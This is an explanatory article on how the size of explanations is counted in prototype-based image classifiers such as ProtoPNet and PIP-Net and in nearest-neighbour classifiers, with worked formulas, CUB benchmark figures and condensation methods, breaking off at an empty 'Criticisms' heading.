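# How many prototypes or retrieved cases an explanation can contain

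## How prototype networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers explain a decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their decisions depend on millions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Some classifiers try to make their decisions understandable by comparing a new photograph with material from their training data and showing the closest matches as the explanation. Each match is one unit of the explanation, and it can be either a prototype, which is a typical image part that the network learns during training, or a retrieved case, which is a whole training photograph that lies close to the new one.

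A prototype network can contain more prototypes than a person can reasonably look at. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, from which most later part-prototype networks descend, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. The model has 10 prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total, and looking at each for ten seconds would take about five and a half hours. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to look at them all. They observe that many papers show only the 10 most activated prototypes (0.5% of the 2,000 here) to represent the whole model.

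Chen and colleagues chose 10 prototypes per bird species before training. Nothing about birds requires that number, and a reviewer of the paper for the NeurIPS 2019 conference asked what would happen if they changed it.

The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 11,788 images, each with a box around the bird, 15 marked body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. The catalogue of the TensorFlow software library lists 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. That is about 30 training photographs per species, or three for each ProtoPNet prototype. The usual second test is Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. Ten prototypes per model make 1,960, a number that Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) set out to reduce in *ProtoPShare*. In both datasets the classes differ in small details, such as a wing bar or a headlight, which suits an explanation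 made of parts. Caltech warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which most of these networks are first trained, so absolute accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Comparisons between models with the same starting network should be less affected.

### ProtoPNet, step by step

A neural network turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), which make up the picture's latent representation. Training moves vectors close together when their pictures, or parts of pictures, matter in the same way for the task. Below, "similar" pictures or parts are always ones whose vectors are close together, whether or not a person would find them alike.

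ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Each of the 49 vectors stands for one patch of the image. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the model can measure the distance d between any prototype and any patch. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

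similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score falls steeply as the distance increases from zero, so very close matches dominate, while a poor match still adds a small positive amount.

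The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype as that prototype's activation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow gives an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The activation measures how well the best patch matches, but not where that patch is or whether other patches match almost as well.

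For each species, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 activations by that species' weights and adds up the results. The network predicts the species with the highest total. Initially, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. After training the rest of the network, Chen and colleagues adjust these weights under a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero, because they want few arguments of the form "it is this species because it lacks the marks of that one". In their worked example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype and 4.392 on a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add 10.891 points to the species' total, along with the contributions from its other prototypes.

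*This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes this last layer as a scoring sheet with only positive weights. That matches the intention, but the original penalty only pushes the unwanted weights close to zero. The layer has 400,000 weights connecting 2,000 prototypes to 200 species, and every prototype with a nonzero weight contributes to the result, whether or not the explanation displays it.

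Up to this point a prototype is a bare vector, with no picture to show. ProtoPNet solves this by projection: it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of the same species. With 30 photographs and 49 patches in each, a prototype has roughly 1,500 candidates. Afterwards it is identical to the vector of a real patch, so the picture on display belongs to the very thing that enters the computation. (Earlier prototype networks used a decoder to draw a picture from the vector, and on natural photographs the drawings did not look realistic.)

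Projection moves the prototypes, which could change decisions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for images that the model classified correctly beforehand. Under their assumptions, the correct species can lose, and any other can gain, at most

m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

points, where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. If the winner leads by at least twice this amount, the prediction stands. The logarithm is always above log 2, so with 10 prototypes per species the lead must be about 14 points even in the best case. The theorem therefore protects confident decisions only, and the required lead grows in proportion to the number of prototypes per species. Chen and colleagues also assume weights of exactly 1 and 0, which the trained model only approximates.

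To display a prototype, the model enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph, which gives a heat map of where the prototype responds. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of the map's values. The same procedure on the new photograph marks the matching region, and the reader sees the two side by side.

ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy on images cropped to the bird, depending on the underlying network. It lost at most 3.5 percentage points against the same network without prototypes, and with two of the six networks it was more accurate. On uncropped photographs, the three versions that Chen and colleagues tested reached 72.7% to 75.7%. *DINO-QPM* (2026) lists 87.9% on CUB for a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that is left unchanged, so a prototype network that matches a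 2018 network without prototypes is no longer close to the best available classifier.

### Nearest neighbours on deep features

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no prototypes and hardly any training, only a store of labelled examples and a way to measure closeness. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) defines it as a classifier that gives an image the most frequent class among the k reference images closest to it.

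Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built a large modern nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet through DINOv2 and stored each image's vector and label. To classify a new image, the system computes its vector with the same network and finds the k nearest stored vectors by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Each neighbour adds a weight to the total for its label, and the label with the largest total becomes the prediction. The weights can all be equal, but Geirhos and colleagues preferred weights that shrink with rank, so nearer neighbours count for more. This version reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 86.3% for a linear layer on the same features.

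Geirhos and colleagues show five neighbours per decision in their figures. In one figure, all five look like sensible matches for the query, but they have four different labels. When the researchers reduced the weight of neighbours that had often contributed to mistakes on the training set, the prediction from the same five pictures changed from wrong to right. A reader who saw the pictures and labels but not the weights could not have known which class the classifier would predict.

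The number of cases that vote on a prediction and the number shown to the user are separate settings. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for 75 neighbours at each layer of a network and offer them as the explanation. A prediction has support only if the neighbours' labels match it at every layer. A person checking how one traffic sign was classified is unlikely to look through 75 images per layer.

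Neighbours can also be used more loosely, without voting on the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traces this use to a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues, in which a trained network decides in its usual way and then reports the training examples nearest in its learned space, much as a doctor cites earlier cases to support a treatment. Because the list plays no part in the decision, its length cannot affect accuracy, but it is also less clear what the list explains. In a true nearest-neighbour classifier, the k cases and their weights completely determine the output, so this doubt arises only when a person sees fewer than k cases.

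### What one unit costs to read

A prototype is a small patch with a heat map or a box, and the reader only has to compare it with one marked region of the new photograph. This seems to take less effort than studying a retrieved case, but the patch has no verbal explanation. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, the match does not specify whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and a rectangular patch often covers several things at once. The box can also mark the wrong place. Davoodi and colleagues found prototypes whose heat map lay on irrelevant background while the rectangle around it included part of the foreground, so a reader would have wrongly thought the model had a sensible reason for its decision. They replaced the boxes with outlines that follow the heat map. Even then, the people they recruited judged ProtoPNet's prototype and the matching region to show the same concept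 only about 40% of the time.

A retrieved case is a whole photograph, so anyone can see what it shows, and no cropping can mislead them. But nothing marks the feature that made the classifier match it to the input, so the reader has to find what the two pictures have in common. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally regard nearest-neighbour classifiers as self-interpretable, but argues that with high-dimensional data the neighbours themselves may be too complex to interpret directly.

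*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports an experiment on CUB in which people judged whether a classifier's answer was right. When the answer was wrong, people who saw whole-image neighbours judged correctly 33.22% of the time, compared with 41.22% for people who saw no explanation. The neighbours of a misclassified bird still look like the bird, which apparently persuaded people that the answer was right. Boxes around matching patches helped people reject more of the wrong answers. Ten prototypes and ten retrieved cases therefore take different amounts of reading, and a count of units is most meaningful when it compares explanations of the same kind.

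### Two claims about smaller explanations

Most work on shorter explanations assumes that fewer units make a model easier to understand. Rymarczyk and colleagues treat this as settled and list small size and low complexity among the desirable properties of an interpretable model. Some prototypes are redundant. Chen and colleagues show the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay, and all three are wings; for a cardinal, all three are heads. A reader would lose little if two of each were removed, but the number of prototypes does not measure how well people understand a model.

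The opposing claim is that making an explanation smaller reduces accuracy or truthfulness. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images by adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets, which also tripled the number of prototypes to 6,000. The extra prototypes may not account for the gain, since combining three networks usually improves accuracy anyway. Elhadri and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which fewer prototypes improve interpretability and more improve predictive performance, and they conclude that nobody yet knows how to find the right number.

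An explanation can be untruthful in two ways. First, the model may use many units but display only a few. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) notes that ProtoPNet's explanation reports a number of prototypes fixed in advance, while the number needed to guarantee the prediction is unknown until someone computes it for that image. Second, the model may contain few units, each of which responds to several different things. *PIP Net* (2023) illustrates this with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy whenever a sun or a dog is present. An existing prototype network could learn a single prototype for both. It would then have fewer prototypes than a network with one for each, but a person shown only the sun patch would not know that a dog also activates the prototype.

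## Ways to count the size of an explanation

Researchers who report that one prototype network gives smaller explanations than another may be counting the prototypes in the whole model, those that respond to a particular photograph, those that belong to a single species, or those shown in a figure. For the same network, the largest of these counts can be 400 times the smallest.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) gives formulas for several of these counts and computes them for three well-known models under the same conditions. It takes most of the definitions from *PIP Net*, but changes one in a way that affects the results.

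### Definitions and formulas

Global size is the number of prototypes with at least one nonzero weight in the last layer, which lets them change the score of at least one species. Prototypes whose weights are all zero are not counted, even if the trained model still stores them, because they never affect a decision. ProtoPool, a network in which species share prototypes, assigns them to species in a separate table, so Schlinge and colleagues look for nonzero entries there instead.

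Local size refers to one photograph. Schlinge and colleagues divide each prototype's activation s by the highest activation that any prototype reaches on that photograph, and count how many of the results exceed 0.1:

local size = number of prototypes with s / s_max > 0.1

If the best-matching prototype has an activation of 6, for example, every prototype above 0.6 counts as active.

Sparsity is the share of weights in the last layer that are zero. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Schlinge and colleagues ignore any weight between −0.001 and 0.001:

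sparsity = number of weights with |w| ≤ 0.001 / number of all weights

They also divide the number of negative weights by the number of positive ones. A ratio of 0 means that no prototype counts against a species, which makes the scores easier to follow.

One measure is the number of prototypes per class, which is 10 in ProtoPNet. It needs no formula, but it has no clear meaning in a model whose classes share prototypes.

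Displayed size is the number of units a person sees for one decision, and the display's designer can set it to any number. When Schlinge and colleagues measured the quality of prototypes, they used only the five most activated ones for each image, since explanations usually show just a few. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) calls five a reasonable number for a visual explanation.

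Most of these counts also apply to retrieved cases. The explanation software from DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, has one setting for the number of examples that represent the entire dataset and another for the number closest to the input. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, global size corresponds to the number of labelled examples stored (1.28 million images in the classifier that Geirhos and colleagues built), and local size corresponds to k, the number of neighbours that vote.

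### What the counts give for birds

Schlinge and colleagues built all their models on ResNet-50 with the same 7 by 7 grid of patches. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and trained every model four times, each time on a different three-quarters of the remaining images. They expected lower accuracy than in the original papers because their training procedure was different. The results below are averages for CUB, with photographs cropped to the bird.

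| Model | Accuracy | Global size | Local size | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 99.30% |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 99.10% |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 96.04% |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 99.31% |

ProtoPool is the smallest model by global size, and PIP-Net is the smallest by local size. About 67% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 82% of ProtoPool's are active on an average photograph. PIP-Net's local size is only 8% of its global size. Despite having the smallest local size, PIP-Net is also the most accurate of the four models compared.

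ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have almost the same sparsity, although their local sizes differ by a factor of 20. Sparsity describes only the fixed connections between prototypes and species, so models with similar sparsity can have many or few active prototypes. ProtoPNet has 400,000 weights, of which 0.70% are nonzero (2,800, or 14 per species). PIP-Net starts with 2,048 candidate prototypes and ends with about the same number of nonzero weights as ProtoPNet.

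Sparsity can still distinguish between models with the same global size. Meinert and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with and without cropping the photographs, and its global size was 2,000 both times. With cropping, its sparsity was 99.36%, or about 13 nonzero weights per species. Without cropping, it was 83.77%, or about 325 nonzero weights per species. Calculating one species' score by hand would therefore involve adding about 25 times as many terms for the model trained without cropping.

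ProtoPNet's sparsity also depends on its starting weights. Schlinge and colleagues could not reach the intended sparsity when the weights for other species' prototypes started at −0.5, as in the original, so they started them at 0.

The ProtoPNet in the table therefore has four correct prototype counts. It can use 2,000 prototypes across all its decisions, an average photograph activates 1,348 of them, each species has 10 of its own, and a typical display shows 5. The 10 is the easiest to misread, because readers may assume that those prototypes fully account for one species' score. Each species has 14 nonzero weights on average, so on average at least four must connect it to prototypes that belong to other species. The species' own 10 prototypes also don't explain the scores of the other 199 species.

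### The threshold for an active prototype

The cutoff of 0.1 in the formula for local size is a convention. *PIP Net* counts a prototype only if its activation is above the same cutoff and it has a nonzero weight. It reports a local size of 12 for its ResNet-50 version on CUB, or 5 if only the prototypes of the predicted species count. Schlinge and colleagues report 68 for the same design. Their formula has no condition on the weights, so it includes prototypes that respond to the photograph but cannot affect any score. Some of the gap may also come from the grid, which was 28 by 28 in the original model.

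For ProtoPNet the discrepancy goes the other way. *PIP Net* lists its local size as 2,000, the same as its global size, while Schlinge and colleagues find 1,348. ProtoPNet's local explanations are 167 times as large as PIP-Net's in the 2023 table, but only 20 times as large in the 2025 table.

A single cutoff also affects models differently. In ProtoPNet, even poor matches keep a small positive activation. Chen and colleagues report an activation of 6.499 for a woodpecker's head prototype, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014. If that was the highest activation for the photograph, a cutoff at a tenth of the maximum is 0.65, and a prototype with a squared distance of 1 still counts as active, although its squared distance is about 700 times as large. With a cutoff at half the maximum, the squared distance would have to be below about 0.04. In PIP-Net, the scores of all prototypes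 at any one patch add up to 1, so few prototypes can pass the cutoff at the same patch.

This may explain an odd pattern in the results for other datasets. PIP-Net's local size is between 68 and 71 on all four datasets that Schlinge and colleagues tested, although its global size is 858 on CUB and 206 on a dataset of animal attributes. On NICO, with ten classes of animals, the order of the models reverses, with a local size of 71 for PIP-Net, 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues interpret PIP-Net's low numbers as evidence that its design limits how many prototypes each image uses. But its local size hardly changes between 200 species and ten classes of animals, so it could equally reflect the grid, which had 49 patches throughout.

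One remedy is to report the size at more than one threshold. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a size curve for explanations that rank the features of an input. For this curve, researchers measure the size at many thresholds and combine the results. The same method would work for prototypes, and it would show whether PIP-Net's explanations stay smaller than ProtoPNet's at 0.05 or 0.5 as well as at 0.1.

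Another remedy is to count by contribution to the decision. *ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) describes a network that classifies an input from a weighted combination of whole training cases. The candidates can be the entire training set, but the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a reader can count how many cases account for 95% of the decision. If the four largest weights were 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.02, the answer would be three. The 95% is still a choice, but it refers to a share of the decision, which is what a reader of the explanation wants to know. ProtoPNet's contributions do not add up to a fixed total, and some can be negative, so the method would need adjusting for that network.

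### Different counts in the same table

In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) compare ten models by "prototype compactness", the number of prototypes used to explain a single category. For CUB, they list 10 for ProtoPNet, 400 for ProtoPShare, 202 for ProtoPool, 12 for PIP-Net, 8.3 for ProtoTree and 1 for their own model.

Only some of these numbers fit the definition. The 10 for ProtoPNet is its number of prototypes per class. The 400 and 202 are global sizes, the totals for all 200 species. ProtoPool gives each species a fixed number of slots, filled from a shared set of prototypes, so no species uses all 202. The 12 for PIP-Net is its local size across all species, and *PIP Net* gives 5 for the predicted species only. The same paper gives a local size of 8.3 for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. This is the average number of prototypes on one photograph's path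 through the tree.

The table makes ProtoPShare look 40 times as large as ProtoPNet, although ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and reduces its 2,000 prototypes to 400. The global sizes are 2,000 for ProtoPNet, 400 for ProtoPShare and 202 for ProtoPool. ProtoSolo's global size is also 2,000, because it keeps ten prototypes for each species. Its entry of 1 is correct under the definition, because it scores each species by only the prototype that matches best.

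Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, tried to avoid such problems with a single score between 0 and 1. It takes account of the number of prototypes and of how much of each picture a person has to look at. Some networks build a prototype from several patches of the same training image, and Willard and colleagues wanted an extra patch to cost less than an extra image. With K classes, P prototypes, q patches per prototype and G patches in the grid, the score is

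(K + K/G) / (P + P·q/G)

A model with one single-patch prototype per class scores 1. ProtoPNet on CUB, with K = 200, P = 2,000, q = 1 and G = 49, scores 0.10. Doubling its number of prototypes would reduce the score to 0.05, while giving each prototype nine patches instead of one would reduce it only to 0.086.

Willard and colleagues call this score prototype sparsity, although it is unrelated to the zero weights that Schlinge and colleagues call sparsity. The formula assumes that a model needs at least one prototype per class, but models that share prototypes between classes can have fewer. One version of ProtoPool has 185 prototypes for 200 species and would score 1.08, which is outside the intended range.

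### Several pictures for one prototype

All these counts treat a prototype as one thing to look at, but a reader often needs to see more than one patch to understand it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, give the example of a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet explains its decision with one patch that contains a red throat, so a reader would probably conclude that the model recognises the red throat. When Ma and colleagues trained a version that shows several patches for each prototype, the matching prototype seemed to represent the grey head and the transition from head to body, with or without red.

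ProtoConcepts changes the prototype from a point in the latent representation to a ball around a point. It gives all patches inside the ball the same similarity score, so the training patches that fall inside it are equally good pictures of the prototype. The change had little effect on accuracy. For example, with DenseNet-161 as the underlying network, ProtoPNet reached 80.1% and its ProtoConcepts version 80.7%. The number of prototypes also stayed almost the same, at 1,980 instead of 2,000.

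To test whether the extra pictures helped, Ma and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations for ten test photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the most activated prototypes for the model's two highest-scoring species and had to say which of the two it had predicted. Those who saw ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were right 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The two groups saw explanations from separately trained models, so part of the difference could come from better prototypes rather than more pictures of each. Either way, people could not reliably tell from ProtoPNet's most activated prototypes which species the model had chosen.

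If a prototype needs several pictures, multiplying the number of prototypes by the number of images per prototype gives a better estimate of the reading effort. This can reverse a comparison. On CUB, the most accurate version of PIP-Net has 495 prototypes and ProtoPNet has 2,000. But *PIP-Net* illustrates each prototype with the ten patches that match it best, which would make 4,950 patches for the whole model, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet at one patch per prototype. The product somewhat overstates the work, because ten pictures of the same bird's eye take less time to read than pictures of ten different things. It is most accurate for prototypes whose patches do not resemble each other, which are also the ones a single picture would misrepresent most.

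### Compactness among twelve properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and grouped their methods under twelve properties. The resulting framework, now a widely used checklist, is called Co-12 because each property's name begins with "Co". Compactness is the property that concerns size, and the reason given for it is that an explanation should not overwhelm the user. The review distinguishes absolute size from relative size and also considers overlap, since repetition makes an explanation longer than necessary.

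*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) applies the Co-12 framework to prototype networks. It recommends counting the prototypes for the whole model and for one decision, then counting how many of them are unique. It cites a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes are identical or visually similar to others.

Nauta and Seifert think the best size for an explanation depends on how many features the classification task requires and how much time and mental effort the user can spare, and they do not propose a target number. A doctor with a patient waiting may have time for three prototypes, whereas someone who checks a model before a hospital adopts it might be willing to study several hundred once.

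They also warn that compactness alone is not enough to judge an explanation. In the sun-or-dog example from *PIP Net*, a single prototype for both would get the best score for compactness, but two would be easier to understand. The same objection applies to every measure in this section, including Willard and colleagues' score and the reading cost, because none depends on what a prototype responds to. Willard and colleagues seem to have recognised this, because when they trained models for interpretability, they averaged their size score with measures of how consistently a prototype marks the same part of the bird and how little its activation changes when they add noise to the image.

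### A small model and a short display

Co-12 lists compactness under the presentation of an explanation, separately from completeness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and Seifert argue that prototype networks are complete by design, because the prototypes and their weights are the model's actual reasoning. That argument holds only if the display contains everything the model uses. They mention a user study that showed participants just the last two prototypes on ProtoTree's path, to reduce mental effort. An average path has about eight, so the display left out most of the model's reasoning.

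A designer can produce an explanation with five prototypes in two ways. One is to train a model that needs only five for the decision, as *PIP Net* reports for its predicted species, but this can reduce accuracy. The other is to take a model with 1,348 active prototypes and show only the top five. This doesn't affect accuracy, because the model still computes its answer from all 1,348, but the hidden prototypes might have changed the answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet's ten most activated prototypes are usually not enough to guarantee its decision.

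A model can show the same number of prototypes even as its memory grows. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a classifier that stores prototypes in a memory and shows the three that best match each image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, increasing the memory from 200 to 5,000 prototypes left accuracy at about 96.7%. The retrieved prototypes became more similar to the new image, as expected with 25 times as many to choose from. These closer matches may well be more helpful, but the three prototypes shown are a much smaller part of the larger model.

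Displays of a whole model can be selective too. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) shows the three most activated prototypes for a single mammogram. To illustrate each model as a whole, it shows ten patches for each of eight "reasonable looking" prototypes. A reader cannot tell from these 80 patches how many of the other prototypes looked unreasonable.

In ProtoConcepts, a prototype whose ball contains no training patches has no picture to display, but the model can still rely on it. Ma and colleagues tested a variant that started with 202 prototypes, of which only about 50 had pictures. The full model reached 85.2% accuracy on CUB, but accuracy fell to 67.7% when they removed the prototypes without pictures and retrained the last layer. An explanation of the full model that displayed every prototype with a picture would have left out about 150 that the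 model relied on.

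## Choosing a few whole cases to stand for a training set

Researchers began looking for small substitutes for a training set in the 1960s to reduce the memory and search time that a nearest-neighbour classifier needs. Hart (1968), in *The condensed nearest neighbor rule*, proposed storing only enough cases for the classifier to label its own training set correctly. Later methods choose cases for people to look at, and often pick different ones.

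### Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule

A subset of the training cases is consistent if every training case has the same label as its nearest neighbour in the subset. Angiulli (2007), in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, describes how Hart's rule finds one. The rule puts the first training case in a store and the rest in a queue. It then goes through the queue, classifies each case by its nearest neighbour in the store, and moves any misclassified case to the store. It repeats this until a complete pass moves no cases.

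Suppose ten cases lie on a line, with class A at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 and class B at 8, 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14. If the rule takes them from left to right, the store begins with the case at 1. The cases at 2, 3 and 6 are classified correctly because the store contains only an A. The case at 8 is misclassified and moves to the store, after which the remaining B cases are classified correctly. On the second pass, the case at 6 is closer to 8 than to 1, so it moves to the store too. The third pass changes nothing, so the rule stops with the cases at 1, 6 and 8 in the store.

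A different order can give a different result. If the rule processes 6 and 8 first, it keeps only those two, which are enough to classify all ten cases correctly. Flores-Velazco and Mount (2019), in *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics*, avoid this problem by sorting the cases by their distance to the nearest case of another class. Their method keeps a case only if no case already kept is closer to it than the nearest case of another class. On the line, it always keeps 6 and 8.

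Consistency guarantees the right label only for the training cases. The pair 3 and 12 is also consistent, but it moves the boundary between the classes from 7 to 7.5, so the label of an input at 7.2 would change from B to A.

### The smallest consistent subset

Finding the smallest consistent subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 cases from 2,000. Adding a case can make a consistent subset inconsistent, which Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch (2014), in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, identify as one reason for the difficulty. In the example, 3 and 12 classify everything correctly, but adding 8 misclassifies the case at 6 as B, because 6 is closer to 8 than to 3. They also prove that even getting within a certain factor of the smallest size is NP-hard.

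Ganian, Vasilakis and Wietheger (2026), in *Improved Learning with Structure*, worked out when the problem becomes easier. They treat the cases as points in a network and measure distance along its links. If the network is a tree, their method takes time proportional to 9^c multiplied by a power of the number of cases, where c is the number of classes. The best earlier method for trees had 64^c instead. With ten classes, 9^c is about 3.5 billion and 64^c is about 10¹⁸. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, any method's running time must grow exponentially with the number of classes. Their result is unlikely to help with photographs, because a network that links every photograph directly to every other is about as far from a tree as possible.

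It is easier to put an upper limit on the size. Gottlieb and colleagues use two properties of the data. The scaled margin γ is the smallest distance between two cases of different classes, divided by the largest distance between any two cases. The doubling dimension D describes how quickly space opens up around a point: any ball can be covered by 2^D balls of half its radius, so D is 1 for a line. A consistent subset then exists with at most

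⌈1/γ⌉^(D+1)

cases, where the brackets mean rounding up. To find one, their method keeps cases that are at least the margin apart, until every other case is closer than the margin to a kept one. No case of a different class can be that close, so the nearest kept case always has the right label.

The limit does not depend on the number of training cases, so adding photographs would not raise it if γ and D stayed the same. But the limit rises quickly with the dimension D. If γ is 0.1, it is 100 cases for D = 1 and 10,000 for D = 3, which is more than the 5,994 training photographs in CUB.

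The method behind the limit also keeps more cases than necessary. On the ten-point line it keeps seven (1, 3, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14). Flores-Velazco and Mount give an example with one class inside a disk and the other outside, where the method keeps over 90% of the cases and other methods keep 3%. They also show that some high-dimensional datasets do need many cases. If one red case lies at the centre of a sphere of blue ones, each blue case in the subset can stand only for the blue cases that are closer to it than to the red one. Four blue cases are enough on a circle, but the number needed grows exponentially with dimension.

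Gottlieb and colleagues tested several methods on seven tasks, each distinguishing one type of forest from the others with 2,000 training cases. With straight-line distance, Hart's rule kept between 31 and 923 cases. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 95.3% on a task where it kept 163 cases, and from 76.2% to 73.8% on one where it kept 855. The second task was also harder with the full training set, so a large condensed set may be a sign that the classes overlap. A version of Gottlieb and colleagues' own method lost almost no accuracy on that task but kept about 1,750 of the 2,000 cases.

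Mislabelled cases also make a consistent subset larger, as Wilson and Martinez (2000) explain in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*. If the case at 13 were mislabelled as A, any consistent subset would have to include it, along with the cases at 12 and 14, which would otherwise be misclassified. The smallest consistent subset would grow from two cases to four, including three needed because of the error.

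### What a condensed set shows a reader

Cases in the middle of a class have little influence on the boundary, so condensation methods tend to discard them. In the example, the two remaining cases are the A closest to the Bs and the B closest to the As, so a reader who wanted to know what a typical A looks like would see the least typical one.

*Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) points out that this reduction also makes clear decisions look less clear. In the full training set, an input at 13.5 is 15 times as far from the nearest A as from the nearest B. If only the A at 6 and the B at 8 remain, the ratio falls to 1.4. The prediction is still B, but the case that supports it no longer looks much like the input.

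Examples near class boundaries can still be useful in an explanation. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which they were often more informative to people than those closest to the input. That seems plausible if the reader already knows both classes and wants to know where one ends. A reader who is new to both probably needs typical examples first.

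### Prototypes that cover their neighbours

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted a set of examples from which a person could get a good sense of the whole dataset. Their prototypes are whole training cases, unlike the learned image parts in ProtoPNet. Each prototype belongs to one class and covers every case less than a distance ε away, and ε is the same for all prototypes. A good set covers each case with a prototype of its own class, avoids covering cases of other classes, and is small. Bien and Tibshirani combine these aims in one quantity and try to make it as low as possible:

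objective = U + W + λ · P

U is the number of cases that no prototype of their own class covers. W is the number of wrong coverings, so a case covered by two prototypes from other classes adds 2. P is the number of prototypes, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Finding the exact minimum is again NP-hard, so the paper uses a greedy method. It starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the objective most, until no addition would lower it. This also ranks the prototypes by usefulness, so a designer who has room for 20 can show the first 20.

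On the ten-point line, let ε be 1.5, so that a prototype covers cases up to one position away. Prototypes at 2, 9 and 13 each cover three cases of their own class. The A at 6 has no neighbour within reach, so only a prototype at 6 can cover it. With λ at 0.5, the two options are:

- four prototypes (2, 6, 9 and 13) with nothing uncovered: 0 + 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.0
- three prototypes (2, 9 and 13) with the case at 6 uncovered: 1 + 0 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

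The set of four is better. If λ rises to 1.5, the totals become 6.0 and 5.5, and the method drops the prototype at 6. The change happens at λ = 1, where a prototype that covers only itself adds as much to the total as it removes. Without it, the nearest prototype to 6 is the B at 9, so a classifier that uses these prototypes misclassifies that training case.

Minimising the same objective can leave a mislabelled case out of the prototypes. If the case at 13 had been labelled A by mistake, making it an A prototype would cover one case correctly and two wrongly, so the objective would be lower without it at any λ. A consistent subset, however, would have to keep it.

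Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, using a distance measure that ignores small differences in slant and thickness. Their most accurate set had 3,372 prototypes and misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% for nearest neighbours on the full training set. They chose the best size by looking at the test results, so 2.49% is slightly optimistic. The set contained 7 of the 1,005 ones but 661 of the 731 twos, because people write twos in much more varied ways than ones. ProtoPNet cannot adapt to such differences because it uses a fixed 10 prototypes per class.

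The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 of the ones and four other digits. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only one new image, itself. Bien and Tibshirani had set λ, the penalty for each added prototype, to just 1/7,291. Any λ above 1 would have excluded all 2,914, but the test error kept falling as λ decreased, so these prototypes improved the classifier even though they summarised almost nothing.

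### Criticisms

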